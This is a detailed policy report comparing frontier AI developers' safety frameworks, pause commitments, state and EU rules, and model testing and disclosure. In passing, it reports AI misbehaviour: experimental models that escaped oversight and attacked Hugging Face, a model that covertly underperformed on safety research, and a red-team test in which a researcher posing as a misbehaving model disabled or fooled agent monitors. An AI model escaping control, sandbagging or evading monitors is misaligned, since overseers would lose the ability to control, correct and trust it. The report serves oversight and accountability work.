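|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 8 April 2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 |

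Anthropic revises its framework most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the fifth version of that year and ends with a log of every change since 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest framework still in use, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

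The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track draw partly on Meta's.

### Which dangers the companies cover

All five companies' frameworks cover help with biological and chemical weapons and some version of losing control over an AI system. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control. Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" when announcing it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

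The frameworks differ more clearly on cyberattacks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta treat them as a separate risk category, while Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks alone. Its four thresholds cover known biological or chemical weapons, new ones, sabotage by a misaligned AI system, and the automation of research.

The companies also treat manipulation differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind added manipulation as a risk that September. OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to satisfy Californian and European rules. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

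OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is close to the definition in California's law.

xAI sorts risks by how a model behaves. Its three groups are abuse potential, such as how easily users can trick a model into breaking its rules; concerning propensities, such as a tendency to deceive; and dual-use capabilities, such as skill at hacking. xAI (2025) explained that one behaviour can matter for some disasters and not others: better hacking makes a rogue AI more dangerous but does little for a bioterrorist.

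### How each company would treat the same model

Suppose a developer finds that its new model, without safeguards, can guide a science graduate through making and spreading a known deadly pathogen. The table shows what each company's rules would require. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use the 2025 wording of their rules.

| Developer | What counts as crossing the line | What the company must then do |
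|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep its existing protections or better: filters, vetted exemptions, tests for ways around the filters, and security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls during development |
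| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for people with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Release only after a governance body accepts the argument that the model is safe |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a defined catastrophe ("high"), or being the unique means of causing it ("critical") | Withhold a high-risk model until safeguards lower the risk; stop developing a critical-risk model |
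| xAI, August 2025 | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted requests | Bring the answer rate below 1 in 20 before release |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all treat this model as having crossed a capability threshold, but could still release it with safeguards. Meta could also release it if the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

xAI's rule works differently because it measures only the safeguards. A model that knows almost nothing about pathogens and a model with expert knowledge would both pass if they refused 96% of restricted requests. The limit is also loose. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker would probably do better than that. xAI (2025) also described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize",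 which leaves it free not to.

The frameworks also differ in the baseline they use to judge a model's risk. OpenAI measures how much a model helps people compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so the release of other powerful models doesn't make a new one look safer. Anthropic similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new weapons. Meta's test for critical risk in 2025 was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could avoid that rating simply because a rival's model was already just as dangerous.

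The two independent developers' commitments differ more for more capable models. OpenAI assigns its "Critical" level to a model that can help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, and promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a model with the same capability, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share policy proposals with governments. It recommends that the whole industry secure such models against well-funded attackers, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

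Their thresholds for automated AI research differ in a similar way. Anthropic's is met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The two rates are not directly comparable because their baselines differ, but Anthropic's threshold would probably be crossed first. The consequences would be milder, though, since Anthropic would have to strengthen its security research, monitor its own AI development more closely and get an outside review of its risk assessment, while OpenAI would have to halt development.

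### Who decides and who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They do this through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

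There is an exception when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so Anthropic's executives need consent from people outside management to use this claim as a main justification.

OpenAI has a similar chain of decision-makers, but their powers differ. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Unlike at Anthropic, no kind of decision automatically needs the board's approval.

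Responsibility is harder to trace at the integrated developers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named several internal councils that could review the company's response to a dangerous model. Version 3.1 has a new governance section, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement. Meta's 2025 framework described reviews by experts and company leaders from several disciplines. xAI planned to make individual employees "risk owners", each responsible for a particular risk. This would make responsibility easier to trace, but it would not by itself give those employees the power to block a release.

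Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside checks. About once a year, a third party must review whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Outside experts must review the substance of a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can order a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticisms of the company.

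The timing weakens this check. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive has already approved it by then. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, but does not yet require this.

The reports give reviewers specific claims to test. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divided its case on misaligned models into eight main claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A critic can challenge one claim and trace what depends on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

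The other companies keep more discretion over outside review. OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it judges that a release needs deeper testing. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". xAI (2026) refers to general standards, including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. None of these arrangements is equivalent to a financial audit, in which an outsider examines the accounts on a fixed schedule whether or not the company thinks it necessary.

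### How the promises to pause changed

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' earlier frameworks and listed conditions for halting development among their features. Anthropic's framework was the best known. In 2023, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

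Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. It now commits to delaying development or release in two situations. The first is when it is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must match their safety standard before it continues.

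This leaves out the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no binding duty to delay in such a race. The promise is also narrowed by the definition of "highly capable", which refers only to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

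Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that total risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stops development while less careful ones continue, those companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

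In 2026, Anthropic made a condition about competitors part of its general safety promise. The condition had previously been an exception to that promise. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and the added risk from Anthropic's own model would be small. Anthropic therefore overstates the change somewhat when it says its old policy applied regardless of what competitors did.

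OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing those that scored "high" or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these limits with rules about the adequacy of safeguards. It also allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

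Those conditions make OpenAI's clause stricter than it sounds in a headline, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The requirement to be "more protective than the other developer" is also easy to meet if the other developer has almost no protections.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, provided for pausing development or release if safeguards were not ready, or using additional measures for the same purpose. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules. This is the broadest competitor condition of the three because it can apply to the whole framework. That month, Google DeepMind (2025) also said it aimed to tell governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

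In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not reduce the risk. The framework had no separate competitor condition, although its "uniquely" test could have a similar effect. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for temporarily shutting down a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. A shutdown could limit the damage from a released model, but it protects less than a rule against training or releasing such a model.

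Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index criticised the industry's changes as weakening safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues had warned of a general decline, in which each reduction makes the next easier to justify because companies can point to one another's weaker safeguards.

Whether Anthropic or its critics are right depends partly on how much Anthropic influences other companies. If a pause at Anthropic would change nothing elsewhere, its argument is strong. But Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, rivals often copy it because they compete for the same staff. If so, rivals may copy a weaker commitment too, and the harm from abandoning the stronger one is larger than Anthropic's own share of the risk. The requirement for board and trust approval addresses the danger that executives will use competitors as an excuse, but not the effect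 on other companies.

On 30 November 2026, after Anthropic had removed the general promise, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. A company can therefore act more cautiously than its written policy requires, but the people who choose such a pause can also end it.

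### OpenAI's changes after its first Critical model

OpenAI's promise to halt faced its first serious test in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. An unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during an internal hacking test.

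On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. The Preparedness Framework had called for a halt at this level only until OpenAI specified suitable safeguards, so the company could end a halt by writing the standard itself. Such a rule can be useful because it forces a company to work on safeguards it might otherwise postpone, but it gives outsiders no say in whether the standard is high enough.

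OpenAI then began to extend its rules to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and which are already used in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

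OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, training takes place without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, and a central system can then cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

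OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended before staff use it, then monitors it closely. Safeguards against misuse by customers become most important at public release. This staged approach addresses risks that a rule applying only at release would miss, such as a model escaping its test environment or sabotaging research months earlier. Constantin puts the computing overhead of monitoring at about 20%, and monitoring would be easy to cut under commercial pressure. The new practices will also have no settled place in OpenAI's published policy until it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

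### What laws require of the frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect models from theft and manage risks from their internal use of AI. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

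The law works mainly by fining companies that break their published commitments. It does not set the thresholds or require a pause. The fines give public promises legal weight, but they could also encourage companies to promise less, and in vaguer terms that are harder to break.

A company's choice of which document to use for legal compliance may also affect which of its commitments can be enforced. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, as a separate statement of its own approach. The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so California may have difficulty enforcing it directly. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate documents and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy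 voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could provide the regular outside check that most of the companies' own frameworks lack.

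The EU Code of Practice goes further on when developers may proceed with a model. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks through a structured process, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). They must define an acceptable level of risk in advance and proceed only if the model stays within it. They also report to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

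The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, but the document adds that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. This puts something like a pause commitment in a legal document. The commitment covers release more clearly than training, and OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, subject to the regulator's view.

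Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers frameworks. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

### Whether the texts follow integration

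Some differences do correlate with ownership. The two independent developers published frameworks first, and they are the clearest about who makes decisions and who can overrule them. This may be partly because each has an unusual oversight structure to write into its rules. A division of Google or SpaceX has to fit its decisions into a much larger corporate hierarchy.

Promises to halt development do not divide by whether a developer is integrated or independent. In the versions compared here, both OpenAI, an independent developer, and Meta, an integrated one, had a rule to halt development at their highest risk level. Anthropic had replaced its general promise to stop with conditional ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included conditions related to competitors. Google took the same position on the EU Code as the independent developers, while Meta and xAI each took a different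 one.

The integrated developers also moved in different directions in the Future of Life Institute's ranking between December 2025 and July 2026. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and published its new framework during that period. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, even though it had replaced its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect.

xAI's documents also allow a comparison before and after the SpaceX merger. The June 2026 framework uses the same three groups of model behaviour as the December 2025 version, in nearly the same words, and adds terminology from the EU Code. In this part of the text, European regulation left a clearer mark than the new parent company did. Five months may be too short, however, for a new parent to change a safety policy.

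## Testing and disclosure when new models are released

All five developers had promised by 2025 to publish safety information about their most capable models. That year, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a model card. Developers have since published more regularly, partly because California's SB 53 now requires it. Disputes are now about what the cards contain and how much outside testers can see.

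Companies made their main promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes promises to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) says companies also promised to report their models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly. These promises were not legally binding, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the day they release a new frontier model.

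The table covers selected releases. For Grok 4.1 and the 2026 models, the information on test coverage and outside testers comes from the Future of Life Institute. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Developer | Model | Release | Model card | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
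| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None at release; in later reports | Unnamed at first; Google named UK AISI in August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | Yes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| OpenAI | Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Yes, in the late card | Outside red-teamers |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | None | None announced |
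| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Yes, except manipulation | UK AISI, US CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Yes | Apollo Research and others |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Yes | UK AISI |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Same day | Brief statements | No organisation named |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | By June 2026 | Yes, except manipulation | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
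| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None at release; in the late card | None named at release |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Same day | Yes, except AI research | None named |

### Late and missing model cards in 2025

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use without publishing anything about safety testing. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit. Google replied that it had tested the model internally. According to PauseAI, Google did not answer direct questions about whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing.

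Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It published a longer technical report in June.

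The dispute resumed on 29 August, five months after Gemini 2.5 became public, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter published by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model.

PauseAI campaigns against the current pace of AI development, but its timeline is based on dated public documents. If Google's August statement is accurate, outsiders did test the model, and the company's failure was in disclosure. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because the public had access and, by PauseAI's account, the version that finally received a model card was essentially the same. The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would rule out this defence in future.

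OpenAI had left a similar gap a few weeks earlier. On 2 February 2025, it released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to paying subscribers. It published the system card 23 days later, as it opened the product to more users. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had finished its safety tests before the first launch.

In April 2025 OpenAI went further and published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Nolan reports that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some merit, since a weaker model adds little danger if the company has properly tested a stronger one, and OpenAI released o3 with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. But it also lets a company decide at each release whether its promises cover the new model.

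xAI took longest of the three to publish a card. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published the card on 20 August, 42 days later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release in public. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI shared no results until August. xAI's draft framework of February had listed tests the company planned to use. xAI could perhaps have argued that Grok 4 fell outside the draft, which covered only future models, but its Seoul commitments had no such exception.

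Late publication of model cards in 2025 did not depend on whether the developer was integrated or independent. The delays at Google, which is integrated, and OpenAI, which is independent, differed by one day. Anthropic, also independent, and Meta, also integrated, both published on the day of release, although Nolan describes Llama 4's card as about as brief as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Meta's change between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

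Meta's documentation changed more than any other company's. For Muse Spark, its flagship model of April 2026, it published a Safety and Preparedness Report with 56 pages of evidence on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, compared with about three pages of comparable evidence from xAI for Grok 4.1.

Meta also reported that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower", as its framework requires before release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted the additional internal and outside testing but still gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment.

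Meta was an integrated developer before and after this change, so integration cannot explain it. SB 53 had come into force, Meta had reorganised its AI leadership, and the new model was more capable than Llama 4. Any of these could have led Meta to publish a longer report, and one company's history is not enough to separate their effects.

Meta became less open in another respect. Anyone could download Llama 4 and test it without permission, but Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so outsiders now need the company's cooperation to check its claims about Muse Spark.

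### Alleged breaches of California's disclosure law

OpenAI faced the first public accusation under SB 53 about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a safety report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this level required extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

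OpenAI denied the breach, arguing that the safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts.

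The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Encode's president is one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers.

OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, but it explained that reading only when it released the model, after it knew that the stricter reading would have required more safeguards. If the ambiguity excuses OpenAI, unclear drafting becomes a useful defence under SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

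California has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. By the end of September, the state was investigating a July cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental models on the AI company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena and mentioned wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reported that the state sued on 16 November.

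The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Disclosure is still part of the case because the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

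### What the companies tested in 2026

The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' tests for five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported results on all five for their flagship models. OpenAI and Meta reported nothing on manipulation, and xAI reported nothing on automated AI research. In the risk assessment domain, reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and xAI a D-. Google DeepMind therefore matched the independent developers in the domain closest to release testing, and the independent developers' average is higher only because Meta and xAI received low grades.

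The companies reached different conclusions about their models' biological and chemical weapons risk. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, and Anthropic could not confidently place Claude Opus 4.7 below its threshold for known weapons, so both applied stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the early-warning level that precedes its threshold. xAI did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level. The companies also use different tests and thresholds, which probably explains part of the variation.

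Developers cannot make every decision from test scores alone. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one standard hacking test, and Anthropic acknowledges that the latest models score close to the maximum on tests of this type. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 was below its automated-research threshold partly because its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to staff and watching how research was going, that the model could not replace senior researchers. This judgment may be the best evidence available, but outsiders cannot repeat the assessment behind it.

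None of the companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use either the AI model or only ordinary tools, such as internet search, and compare how well each group completes a task related to a real danger. This directly tests whether access to the model makes people more capable of causing harm, while a written exam for the model gives only indirect evidence.

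Some companies had run such trials on earlier models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7 it relied on expert red-teaming and automated tests. OpenAI has mentioned no randomised trial since GPT-5's system card. Panoplia Laboratories tested novices in a laboratory trial that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial. Google DeepMind also ran a controlled experiment on manipulation, comparing people who talked to Gemini 3.1 Pro with people who had no AI. It measured the model's influence on participants rather than their ability to harm others.

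Laboratory trials take time, and companies now replace their flagship models every few months, so the only results available on release day may come from an older model. Relying on them is tolerable if the new model is only slightly better, but it becomes risky when several small improvements add up without a new trial.

Google DeepMind's short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the company regards as its last "new" flagship. Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and that the card did not mention them. In its grading sheet, the institute nevertheless credits Google with describing all such changes. Anthropic and Meta said they had released exactly the versions they tested.

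### What outside testers could see

OpenAI used the widest range of outside testers. For GPT-5.5, they included both government institutes, Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, citing limited capacity and a longer project with OpenAI already under way. Anthropic named only UK AISI for Opus 4.7, and one of the institute's reviewers criticised its "minimal external footprint". The two independent developers therefore had the widest and narrowest ranges of testers among the four companies that reported outside testing.

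The table compares the terms on which these outsiders worked, based on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets and survey.

| Developer | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings | Finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval | No |
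| Google DeepMind | Model with the relevant filters off | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary | Not stated |
| Meta | Model without safety training or filters | Not stated | Terms not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic | Unreleased version with its full reasoning visible | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review | Not stated |
| xAI | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

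Testers benefit from access to a model without safety training because a normal model may refuse to answer, and they could mistake the refusal for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI also gave UK AISI early versions of its safeguards and the design of its monitors so that AISI could look for weaknesses more efficiently. But two or three weeks is a short time to test a model that may have taken months to build, and testers sometimes received an earlier version than the one the company released.

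Financial ties between developers and testers are another concern. Google DeepMind pays its testers, and OpenAI offers payment, which some testers decline. Both companies say that payment does not depend on the findings. OpenAI described only METR and the two government institutes on its list as free of both financial ties and commercial dependence. Meta did not say how independent its testers were. Its list includes Scale AI, in which Meta took a 49% stake in June 2025 while hiring Scale's chief executive to lead its own AI work. Scale AI was therefore not an independent tester of Muse Spark, though it may have tested the model competently.

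None of the flagship models' documents mentions an independent review of the company's own evaluations. In such a review, outsiders check whether the developer's tests were good enough and whether its conclusions follow from the results, rather than testing the model themselves. The nearest example is METR's review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research, but that report is a company-wide assessment, not an evaluation of a particular flagship model.

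After release, developers also use bug bounties to pay outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. Both require confidentiality agreements. Google pays up to $20,000 and leaves the timing of disclosure largely to the researcher. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but not the behaviour of its models, so someone who found a way to get weapons advice from Grok would not qualify for a reward.

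### Models in use before the public sees them

OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad use by its own staff. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving an answer that made it look worse. The institute calls it the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, but the institute's survey also records Meta's answer that outside tests of Muse Spark ended before broad internal use.

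The order matters because a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while only employees are using it. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from models that the public could not yet use. OpenAI acknowledged the risk from internal use in the survey and said it was speeding up work on internal safeguards. It already uses another AI model to check its internal coding agents' conversations, including their written reasoning, for signs of misalignment.

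Testing only a company's public flagship can also miss its strongest system. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released generally. METR tried a different approach in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how staff used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model on the day of its release.

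Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks to test the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which stand in for a model's written reasoning. A tester with only two weeks of access to the model could not have found the weakness in the monitors, because they were part of Anthropic's internal systems.

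METR later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Two integrated and two independent developers took part in the company-wide assessment, so willingness to open internal systems does not differ by ownership either.

Companies sometimes volunteer damaging information without an outside tester. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without telling its users. OpenAI made smaller admissions in the survey. It said it was still implementing its Preparedness Framework a year after publishing the current version, while Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially in place and Google DeepMind described its own as fully in place. OpenAI also said it had no written policy of notifying authorities when a model exceeds its limit for acceptable risk. These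 answers are unverified, so a company that judges itself more strictly than the others will look worse.

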